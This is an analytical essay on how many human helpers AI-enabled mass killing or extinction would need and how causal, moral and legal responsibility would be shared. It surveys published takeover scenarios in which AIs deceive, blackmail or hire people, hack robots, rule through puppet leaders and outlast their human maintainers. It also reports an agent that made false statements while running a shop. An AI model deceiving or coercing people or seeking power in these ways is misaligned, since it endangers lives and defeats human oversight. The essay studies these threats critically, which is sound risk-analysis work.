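# How much human cooperation AI-enabled mass harm would require, and who would be responsible

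## What counts as human cooperation, and what counts as responsibility

Some researchers and company executives have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people on a large scale. They and their critics disagree about how much human help that would take. On one view, an AI could do little physical damage unless a great many people carried out the work for it, because a computer program has no hands. On other views, a few people would be enough, or people who didn't know what they were part of, or nobody at all. The answer matters for safety and blame, because people who refuse to help can sometimes stop a killing, and anyone who does help may be held responsible for the result.

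In three hypothetical cases, an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, sending messages and spending money) causes the deaths of the same hundred people. In the first, it works through software alone, and no human does anything once it has started. In the second, the plan includes physical work, so the agent hires contractors over the internet, who do the work without learning its purpose. In the third, one person does the physical work and knows exactly what it is for.

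How many people AI-enabled mass harm requires is a separate question from who is responsible for the deaths, and fewer helpers does not necessarily mean less human blame. Forty contractors may deserve no blame if they knew nothing about the harm they were contributing to. Someone who did none of the physical work may still deserve a great deal. Even when an AI agent has no human helpers, a user and a developer are involved. The user is the person or organisation that gave the agent its task, which may have been an innocent one. The developer is the company or group that trained the AI model and released it or runs it.

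### What an AI agent can do today

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an AI agent as a system that can perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment, pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight". In practice a person usually keeps some control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, includes only systems that can do most tasks independently, though they may still depend on someone for critical decisions, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. In spring 2026 the company Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. The owners gave Luna 100,000 dollars, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the products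 and set the prices, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described, and it posted job adverts, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with employee schedules and placed large orders that the shop did not need. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a public register of AI incidents, also reports that Luna made false statements about the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake. This is a single experiment, but it shows that an agent can use text, money and software to get strangers to work for it.

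### Why the size of the harm matters

Mass harm means the death or serious injury of dozens of people or more in one event or campaign, up to human extinction. Recent statutes set the threshold at 50 or 100 people. Extinction is part of the debate. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warned that unchecked progress in AI could end in large-scale loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

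A single failure in one place can kill a hundred people in an afternoon. One person might be enough to cause it, and it may be over before anyone has had time to object.

A million deaths is ten thousand times as many as a hundred. Unless the harm spreads by itself, somebody has to repeat the work, or the agent has to gain command of something that already operates on that scale, such as an army. A long campaign also gives helpers more chances to realise what they are doing and stop, and gives governments time to step in.

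Extinction is harder still. It would require killing people who hide or fight back, and people who live far from anything a computer controls. If the AI is to keep running afterwards, it must also do without the workers who maintained it. We could therefore learn little about extinction from proof that one person and a machine could kill a hundred people. Showing that extinction would take an enormous workforce would likewise give no reassurance about a hundred deaths.

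Responsibility also changes with scale. Courts, witnesses and relatives who want an explanation are still there after a hundred deaths. Holding people responsible for extinction can only do good beforehand, when they decide what to build and which jobs to accept, because nobody would be left afterwards to blame anyone.

### Before, during and after the harm

Humans may have to contribute to AI-enabled mass harm at three different times, and a claim that AI "needs people" can be true of some but not others.

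Before an AI can cause harm, people have to build it, deploy it and supply it with power. Developing a leading system from scratch takes specialised labour, very large datasets and a great deal of computing hardware, and it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues. Workers also have to collect, clean and label the training data. Deploying an agent can take human help too. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that his company signed the shop's lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits, according to SFist (2026). If all this counts as cooperation, then so does the work of an electrician who wired the data centre, who contributed to the hundred deaths roughly as the worker who made the steel for a knife contributes to a stabbing. By that definition, everything an AI has ever done has required human cooperation, and the claim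 that mass harm requires many humans is true but uninformative.

The three versions of the example differ in who does the physical tasks during the harm, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether an AI could kill without help. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people through online labour platforms gains all their physical abilities, such as driving, moving objects and meeting others face to face. One platform, RentAHuman, exists to let agents hire humans. At Andon Market, too, people run the shop floor, though Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

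Machines could in principle take over some of this work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that he expects to exist, possibly within a few years. It would have no body, but it could use a computer to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment, and to give directions to humans. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence up to December 2025, found that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not yet do useful work with robots, such as household chores. On that evidence, an AI agent whose plan required varied physical work in unfamiliar places would mostly have to find people to do it.

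An AI that has to survive to reach its goal also needs somebody or something to keep it running after the harm. Running a model, like training it, requires computing hardware, which needs electricity, cooling and spare parts. If a hundred people have died, the power stations still work and this stage adds no difficulty, but it may be the hardest stage if most of a society has died. An AI that pursued a destructive task without providing for its own future could fail a week later and still have done the damage.

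### Four kinds of helper

A driver who carries a crate across town on an AI agent's instructions is a knowing helper if he understands what the crate is for, and an unwitting helper if he has no idea and the job looks like every other job he did that week.

Suppose instead that the client would not say what was in the crate and offered ten times the usual rate, and the driver asked no questions. He too doesn't know what he is carrying, but he could easily have found out, so he is a careless helper. A coerced helper acts under threat or blackmail. For example, the agent might have obtained the driver's private messages and threatened to send them to his family if he refuses.

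A person may fit more than one label. A coerced helper may understand everything or nothing, because coercion concerns his freedom and the other labels concern what he knows. A helper can also change kind partway through. If the driver stops, looks inside the crate and drives on, he is a knowing helper from then on.

The number of helpers a plan needs shows little about how hard it would be to carry out unless we also know how many of them would know its purpose. Any one of fifty knowing helpers might refuse or go to the police, whereas a plan that uses fifty unwitting helpers depends on none of them finding out in time to stop it.

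### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" has at least three meanings here. A person is causally responsible for a death if their actions helped cause it, morally responsible if they deserve praise or blame for it, and legally responsible if a legal system will punish them or make them pay compensation for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* shows that someone can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. A young child can cause an outcome but isn't the sort of agent whom it makes sense to blame. An adult may flip a switch and set off an explosion that she had no reason to expect, and we may well not blame her. Legal responsibility can differ from both causal and moral responsibility. A court may order a company to pay for damage that nobody in particular deserves blame for, and plenty of blameworthy conduct is legal.

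In the version with contractors, all three meanings matter. The contractors are among the causes of the hundred deaths. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they knew, and a prosecutor might ignore them and look for the user. The agent is also a cause, but that doesn't show it is to blame, since a storm can be a cause too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the arrangement as a chain, in which a human gives a task to an agent and the agent gives tasks to the people it hires, with responsibility spread along the chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "crises of accountability" among the growing concerns about powerful agents.

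### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and were aware enough of what they were doing.

A bank clerk lacks control when a robber points a gun at her and tells her to open the vault, even though she knows what she is doing and what will follow. The philosopher Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, counted it as the opposite of freedom when someone forces a person at gunpoint "to do what otherwise he would not do". A coerced helper's excuse, if there is one, is this lack of control. The excuse is weaker when the threat is weaker, and few people would accept fear of embarrassment as an excuse for helping to kill a hundred people.

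The last words of Schlick's phrase also matter, because a driver whom the agent blackmails might gladly have helped anyway. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example is similar. A man called Black stands ready to make Jones perform a certain action, but Jones does it for his own reasons and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Philosophers still argue over whether the example works. If it does, a threat alone does not excuse the helper, and one has to ask whether the threat is why the helper acted.

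*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives an example of how responsibility depends on knowledge. John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to deserve blame, even though he had full control over pressing it. Someone who unknowingly helps cause mass harm is in the same position.

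The excuse weakens if John's ignorance was his own fault, perhaps because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button. Most philosophers think that blameworthy ignorance does not fully excuse, which is why the careless helper needs a separate label. They disagree about when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman argues that we cannot choose our beliefs at will, so we can be at fault for ignorance only through some earlier act, such as throwing away the booklet. Since blame for that act also requires awareness, carelessness would be blameworthy only if it went back to a moment when the person knew they were doing wrong. Critics answer that this excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though she never thought of the danger. The driver with the absurdly generous client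 is an easier case, because he very likely noticed something odd and decided not to ask.

Philosophers disagree about how much a helper must have understood to be responsible for a harm, which matters for people who work for an AI agent. Some require a belief that this particular kind of harm might follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. A contractor who thinks he is helping with a burglary, but is in fact helping with a massacre, may be responsible for the massacre on the second view but not on the first.

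"Knowledge" is also probably too strong a word for the condition. Gideon Rosen imagines a man, Dorfman, who buys arsenic from a notorious liar and poisons his wife with it. Dorfman has no good reason to believe it is arsenic, so he does not strictly know that it is, but he is as much to blame as if he did. By the same reasoning, a helper who believes an agent's account of a murderous plan and joins in is not excused by the fact that agents are often wrong.

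The same two conditions apply to users and developers. A developer seldom knows what a given agent will do on a given day. But Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators should hold developers and owners legally accountable for harms they can reasonably foresee and prevent, including harms that foreseeably arise from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. By that standard, a developer who had good reason to expect deaths of this sort, and could have prevented them, is not excused by not knowing who would die or how. If nobody in the chain meets both conditions, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody qualifies for it.

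## The view that many humans would be needed

People who believe that AI-enabled mass harm would need many humans usually start with physical work. Most plans to kill a hundred people require someone to obtain materials, move them, and set up and repair equipment. This work is slow, and an AI agent can't speed up a delivery by thinking faster. Much of the work also takes skill that a technician learns over years and could not fully write down. The agent may know every published manual, but if it has to guide a beginner by phone, the beginner's physical skill limits what gets done.

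An AI that has to keep running after the harm would need even more people. People run its power stations and the specialised factories that make its replacement chips, and those factories rely on mines, chemical plants and shipping. To do without people, the AI would have to take over that whole chain before it harmed the people who run it. Building enough robots to do this would take a great deal of human labour, probably over years, which would give governments and other AI systems time to notice and respond. On this argument, an AI that needed to survive would do better to keep people alive and be useful to them.

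A larger workforce gets more done, but it is also more likely to include somebody who refuses, makes a mistake or reveals the plan. Those who think killing on a large scale would require many people therefore see that requirement as a safeguard.

### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the view a more general basis in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Humans today can do far more than humans could ten thousand years ago because of tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions rather than better brains. By the same reasoning, an AI could outperform every person at reasoning and still have very little power if people gave it little access, money or authority. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to focus on keeping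 capable systems from acquiring power.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even if an AI still depended on human labour, it could increase its power by paying individuals or companies, covertly influencing leaders and public opinion, or hacking critical infrastructure. In response to the suggestion that such an AI would prefer to trade with people, the paper argues that any deal would probably last only until the AI had the capabilities it needed to take over.

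The reply doesn't refute the distinction between intelligence and power, since the engineer's power comes from the people who answer her calls. But we can't infer from the distinction how many people she has to call. One minister may be more useful to her than a thousand labourers. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reason to think that an AI would have to get its power from somewhere, which is a weaker claim than that it would need many helpers.

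### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most detailed attempt to work out what an AI would need to cause human extinction is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human being, and did not estimate how likely this was or consider whether an AI would want to do it.

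The RAND team examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer wrote that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive. Pandemics were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, so the AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out. The climate scenario required manufacturing very potent greenhouse gases on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report, the team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification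 of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

The report therefore did not fully support the hypothesis, although readers often take it as reassurance. Its most reassuring part is the list of four capabilities an AI would need in any of the scenarios. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction, and control over the physical systems that create the threat. It would have to persuade or deceive humans into helping while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to survive and operate without human maintainers, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. But Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

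Two of the four capabilities concern humans, and they are hard to combine. The AI needs people at first, but later it must manage without them because the people it kills include those who kept it running. In the pandemic scenario, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to the report as quoted by The Sociable. This is good support for the argument about upkeep, at least for extinction and for an AI that has to outlive its victims.

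RAND's report is much weaker support for the claim that an AI would need many helpers. Its condition is that the AI can persuade humans to act, and that could mean six people or six million. For the pandemic scenario, RAND held that the AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to act in the physical world, but that also sets no minimum number of people.

### A much lower bar

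The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such dangers, published a rebuttal the following month, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to three methods humans had already thought of. Its main complaint was that RAND had assessed whether an AI could kill everyone, when it should have assessed whether an AI could take control. Those who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory argued that once an AI controlled a population, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period it liked. It could also steal money and hire people for the physical work, so it would not need to wait for better robots.

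Rotterdam shows that a conqueror may need to kill very few people, but the Dutch surrendered to a large army that was already in their country. An AI that wanted to rule by force would need an equivalent of that army, and human soldiers sometimes refuse orders. The Observatory's argument therefore suggests that control requires fewer deaths, but about the same number of helpers.

A reader who commented under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* complained that the rebuttal changed the standard, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction. The complaint is fair, but that limit is also why the report says so little about mass harm in general. By RAND's standard, a nuclear war that killed seven billion people would not count as extinction. The Observatory pointed out that the report treats two of its routes to nuclear war as serious risks. An AI could deceive key individuals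 who have the authority to use nuclear weapons, or it could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems. The first route would require only a handful of deceived officials, and the second might require no human cooperation. An essay in the magazine Noema similarly calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely but accepts that people could misuse much less capable AI to cause "massive death".

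### The arithmetic of exposure

The remaining part of the case, that somebody will talk, applies to plans to kill a hundred people as well as to plans to cause extinction, and it is the easiest part to quantify. If each knowing helper has a 0.99 probability of staying silent and loyal until the plan is complete, the helpers decide independently, and a single defection ruins everything, then a plan with *n* helpers survives with probability 0.99ⁿ. That probability is 0.90 for 10 helpers, 0.37 for 100, and about 0.00004 for 1,000. It falls below one half at 69 helpers.

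The result depends heavily on the loyalty figure, which is only an illustration. At 0.999 per person, a plan with 1,000 helpers has the same 0.37 chance that a plan with 100 helpers had before. At 0.9, the chance falls to 0.35 with only 10 helpers.

The assumption that helpers defect independently matters just as much. Members of a sect or a military unit tend to stay loyal or defect together. In the extreme case, if there is a 99 per cent chance that all of them stay loyal and a 1 per cent chance that all of them defect, the plan survives with probability 0.99 however many there are. Real groups fall between this extreme and full independence. A defection also does not always stop a plan, because the police may not believe the defector or may act too late. If each of 100 helpers had an independent 1 per cent chance of defecting, and only one defection in ten stopped the plan, it would have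 a 0.90 chance of survival.

### What real leaks suggest

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the risk from real cases. He wanted to show that claims such as a faked moon landing would require impossibly good secret-keeping. His model treats leaks as rare, random events. If *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* of giving it away in a given year, then the probability *L* that it is out after *t* years is

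L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed. For PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), he counted 30,000 people over six years. For the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, he counted 6,700 people over 25 years. For the use of unsound forensic evidence by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), he counted 500 people over six years. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each story came out, and solved for *p*. The first two cases gave about 4 leaks per million people per year, and the FBI case gave 245. He used the lowest figure to favour the conspirators.

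These rates make secrecy look easier than the simple calculation does. The table gives the probability that a secret survives. For the two estimated rates, that is the probability over one year.

| People who know | Each stays loyal with probability 0.99 | Grimes, lowest leak rate | Grimes, highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | over 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.37 | over 0.999 | 0.98 |
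| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.996 | 0.80 |

Grimes concluded that large conspiracies soon fail, but he was considering secrets that people must keep for decades. At his lowest leak rate, about 2,500 people can keep a secret for five years with at most a 5 per cent risk of a leak, and 1,257 can keep it for ten. For one year, the same formula allows almost 13,000 people at the lowest rate but only about 215 at the highest. A plot that takes a few weeks would be easier to keep secret than any of these.

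His rates may not apply to a plan for mass killing. The people in his three cases had ordinary jobs in government agencies, and many probably thought they were doing nothing wrong. His model also counts only leaks by people already inside, whereas someone recruiting for a massacre has to approach strangers, some of whom will refuse and call the police. Nobody has measured how often that happens. A loyalty of 0.99 may also be too low for committed fanatics and far too high for people recruited through an advert.

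The formula also mistakenly uses φ, a probability, as a yearly rate. Because φ can never exceed 1, the formula gives even a secret known to ten million people at least a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. If people leak independently, that chance should be (1 − p)^N, the rule behind the 0.99 calculation. The two formulas give similar results when few leaks are likely, as in the table's columns for Grimes up to 100 people. When the group is very large or its members are very likely to leak, the published formula overstates the chance that the secret will last.

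Readers of the journal found a different mistake within days. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula assumes a constant rate of leaks, yet Grimes had also used it for groups that shrink as members die. Some of his curves therefore showed the chance that a secret was already out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point. The journal's handling editor replied that the error understated the risk of exposure and did not affect the results for groups of constant size. Grimes later restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* so that it adds up the changing risk over time.

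The data are a bigger problem than the algebra. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that nobody can derive a general leak rate from three examples when one is more than 50 times the others. All three are also secrets that came out, so the sample excludes any that people kept successfully. Grimes acknowledged that this might make his rates too high, but he thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) rejected the argument and maintained that at least some kinds of conspiracy do not tend to fail. A conspiracy can also succeed before it is exposed. People planning a killing need to keep it secret only until they carry it out, so exposure may come too late to protect anyone.

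### How many of them know

Grimes says that where some participants are unaware of a deception, only those with adequate knowledge of it count towards *N*. But for PRISM he used the entire NSA staff of 30,000, while admitting that far fewer people would have known about the programme. If only 300 of them knew, the leak rate per person who knew would be a hundred times the rate he used.

The same adjustment greatly changes the result of the simple calculation. At a loyalty of 0.99, a plan with 1,000 knowing helpers has almost no chance of success. If only ten of the 1,000 know the plan's purpose, its chance is 0.90, provided the other 990 never find out. But enough unwitting helpers can also bring a plan down. If each of the 990 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working out the purpose and stopping the plan, the overall chance of success drops to about 0.34.

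The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows that an organisation can cause mass harm while most of its workers don't know what they are working on. The two bombs dropped on Japan killed well over 100,000 people. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them built or operated plants without knowing what the plants were for, and many found out from the news about Hiroshima. *Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that a few dozen men had known the full meaning of the project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known that it involved atoms. That estimate is probably too low, because hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos knew they were designing a bomb. But even if 5,000 people had known, they would have been less than 4 per cent of the workforce.

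The 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project are fair evidence for the view that many humans would be needed, though some of their effort went into inventing something nobody had made before. The project's secrecy is weaker evidence for it. Among the scientists who knew the project's purpose, Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left on grounds of conscience before the bomb was finished. Klaus Fuchs and several others leaked information, but to the Soviet Union, which wanted its own bomb and had no wish to stop the work. A worker with doubts could hardly have gone to the police, since the government was running the project. The argument that involving more people makes exposure more likely to stop a plan assumes that they can tell someone able and willing to intervene, which is reasonable for a criminal using an AI agent but a poor assumption for a state.

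Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect with no government backing, had about 10,000 followers in Japan in 1995, plenty of money and several trained scientists. On 20 March that year, five members and their five drivers carried out a nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway that killed 13 people and injured thousands. The leaders had kept their weapons work within an inner circle, without ordinary followers knowing. Prosecutors eventually charged about 190 members across all of the sect's crimes, which gives a rough idea of how many knowingly took part in any of them.

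The secret was already getting out by then, but not soon enough to prevent the attack. The sect had killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier, a national newspaper had reported suspicious chemical traces near its compound in January, and the police were preparing a raid when the sect attacked the trains.

Yet the sect killed far fewer people than its leaders intended, and its attempts with biological weapons killed nobody. That fits the claim that such physical work is difficult, even for a group with years to practise. It is less consistent with the idea that the main obstacle is a shortage of people, because Aum had thousands of obedient followers and used only a small fraction of them. It was short of expertise, which a capable AI might supply.

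## The view that a few helpers, or none, would be enough

Writers who think an AI could kill on a large scale with few or no human helpers rarely deny that this would take physical work. They expect the AI to hire or trick a small number of people, take over robots, or invent technology that makes most of the labour unnecessary. Most of them write about takeover or extinction rather than a hundred deaths.

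### A population of AIs with internet access

Holden Karnofsky's version does not depend on superhuman intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that can do everything a person working remotely can do, but no more. He leaves aside why they would coordinate against humanity and asks whether, if they did, they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

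Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has trained one can use the same hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many by adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. That number equals about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. The inputs are rough guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, the company could still run 30 million.

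These 300 million AIs would have no bodies, but Karnofsky argues that they could still be a threat. If a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, we would be worried, so we should also worry about AIs in the same position. Such AIs could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money from research and trading.

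The comparison shows that lacking a body need not be a decisive weakness. But it leaves open how much human help the AIs would need, because the people on the other planet would also have to find somebody on Earth to do the physical work.

Karnofsky accepts that humans could switch off the servers, so the AIs would first need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run safely. Human allies could rent it in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to notice. He lists several ways to win such allies. People who accept a promise of good treatment after the AIs take charge are knowing helpers, those who are deceived are unwitting, and those who are blackmailed are coerced. Later, "unwitting, or allied" humans might manufacture robots that the AIs could secretly control.

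He never says how many people all this would take. The phrase "a few human allies" appears only in an appendix about a world with very few AIs. There, a single AI hacks into some servers, copies itself and earns money until its allies are running a huge number of AIs for it. To an outsider, the allies might look like people renting computers for a trading business. A few people might be enough to start such a business, but equipping an army of robots could take many more.

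### A couple of assistants

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass every human at almost every mental task. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or asking people. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It could also take over robots, but they think a superintelligence might not need any, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

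A crime boss in prison shows that someone can direct violence without being there. But he usually depends on an organisation he built while he was free, and its members know they are working for a criminal. He is a better example of someone with many knowing helpers than of someone who gets by with two assistants.

Another part of the supplement, *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, explains why two assistants might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure", using our computers, factories, robots and laboratories to build more advanced ones, and repeating the process until it no longer needed us. Millions of people would keep the power stations running, as they do now, without knowing that the AI meant to replace them. The AI would therefore have to recruit only the two assistants, but it would depend on far more people.

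Two recruits could replace an industrial workforce only if several premises about technology are true. The AI must be far better than any human at inventing things. Physics must allow a technology that begins in an ordinary laboratory and then multiplies on its own, such as the microscopic self-replicating factories in the book's fictional account of an AI called Sable. The AI must also get the design right after few failures, since two people can't run thousands of experiments, and it must finish before anybody stops it. Microscopic things can copy themselves within hours, as bacteria do, but nobody has built a microscopic factory that can make computers and power plants.

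*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives little evidence for these premises. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to the book, argues that it relies on vague theory, parables and fiction. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to doubts about the details by describing Sable's route as one of many that lead to the same end. They write in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that if humans blocked one route, the AI would find another, perhaps by founding a religion or buying robots to build its own laboratory.

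Many routes help the AI only if one can work when others fail. Ten independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, give a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same invention, and that invention has a 10 per cent chance of being possible, the chance that any of them works can't exceed 10 per cent. A religion and a fleet of robots are separate ways to obtain labour, but with either one the AI would still need a replacement for human industry.

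An AI would need that replacement only if it had to outlive humanity. A couple of helpers might be enough for an AI that set out to kill a hundred people.

### Robots as a foothold

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, comes closest to saying that an AI would need no human helpers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The three write that one individual could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. In their simplest scenario, the agent hacks into humanoid robots and uses them to attack humanity with biological weapons. It then gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, taking longer than a human lifetime if necessary. They add that other plans could be faster and rely less on robots.

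No human in this scenario helps the AI after its release, but somebody did release it, possibly on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that someone instructed to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but a more capable agent with the same instructions would be carrying out a human's attack.

The scenario is weakest in the period just after the killing. An AI's plan may allow for a century of waiting, but its servers need electricity every day, and the people who ran the grid would be dead. The AI would therefore need the last of RAND's four capabilities, the ability to operate without human maintainers. A few robots with solar panels might last for years by salvaging parts, but they would wear out, and any replacements they built from scrap would probably be worse.

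The AI would be more likely to succeed if capable robots were already common when it attacked. They are not yet common, according to the evidence in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report, but people may build them for ordinary commercial reasons. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander dismisses the old idea that nobody would let an AI near a factory, and he expects investors to compete to build thousands of automated factories.

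Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower loss of control in which no AI attacks anyone. Companies and armies hand decisions to AIs because their rivals have done so, until switching the systems off would destroy people's livelihoods. This would involve most of society, but everyone could be making a sensible choice, and nobody would need to intend the result.

### One country first

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI would need robots on an enormous scale to cause extinction, but would not need nanotechnology, which builds things with atomic precision. He observes that many people doubt both superintelligence and nanotechnology, and so find a scenario that requires both even less likely. He therefore asks whether an AI could still kill everyone if neither were possible.

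He thinks an AI could do this in three steps. It would first take power in one country with human cooperation, perhaps by secretly advising a politician who wins an election, or through a staged coup. Robots would then build more robots until they could run an economy without people. The AI would attack the rest of the world only after that, partly with that country's weapons.

Turchin gives no number of helpers. Since the AI would rule in secret through "human puppets", only a handful of people might know about it. But a puppet president would govern through civil servants, soldiers and police officers, who would all be working for the AI without realising it. Turchin's route could therefore involve very few knowing helpers and millions of unwitting ones. Anyone who became suspicious would, like a worker on the Manhattan Project, have no authority to turn to.

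He also distinguishes three outcomes that other writers tend to conflate. An AI could kill everyone without robots if it didn't need to survive afterwards, and it could rule living humans without robots by enslaving them. It would need an independent robotic economy only to run the world after humanity had gone.

### What each author assumes about people

In the table, an AI's own preparations count as part of the harm, so "before" covers only the people who build the technology and put it into use.

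| Author | Before the harm | During the harm | After the harm | Do the helpers know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Companies that build AIs and use them throughout the economy | An unstated number of allies and robot-makers; "a few" allies at first if there are few AIs | Not stated | Some do; others act under deception or threat |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI companies and existing industry | Possibly two assistants, plus the workers who already run the infrastructure | Nobody, once the new technology works | Not necessarily |
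| Hendrycks and colleagues, robot scenario | One person who releases the AI, and the robots' makers | Nobody recruited by the AI | Nobody | The person who releases it may; the makers do not |
| Turchin | AI developers, by implication | Puppet rulers and the country they govern | Nobody | The rulers may; most of the country does not |

Every author describes a scenario that depends on people at the start, and all except Hendrycks and colleagues expect the AI to use human help while it carries out the plan. Someone who believes that AI needs human cooperation could accept that much. The two sides disagree about whether the helpers would have to know what they were doing, and about how long the AI would keep needing them.

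### How long the dependence lasts

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a threshold for when AIs would stop depending on humans. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died, using its own chips, power supply and robots. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would destroy themselves too. AIs might reach it partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed. She also thinks AIs could control the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. She puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half.

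The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Cotra and Lee also discuss a halfway stage, in which an AI supplies all the knowledge and directs people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that a thousand or a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee first says tens of millions, then admits he doesn't know the number but is sure it is more than thousands. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but if the last 1 per cent requires a person, that person has to be in Chile. The same is true of logging and of replacing cables on telephone poles all over the world.

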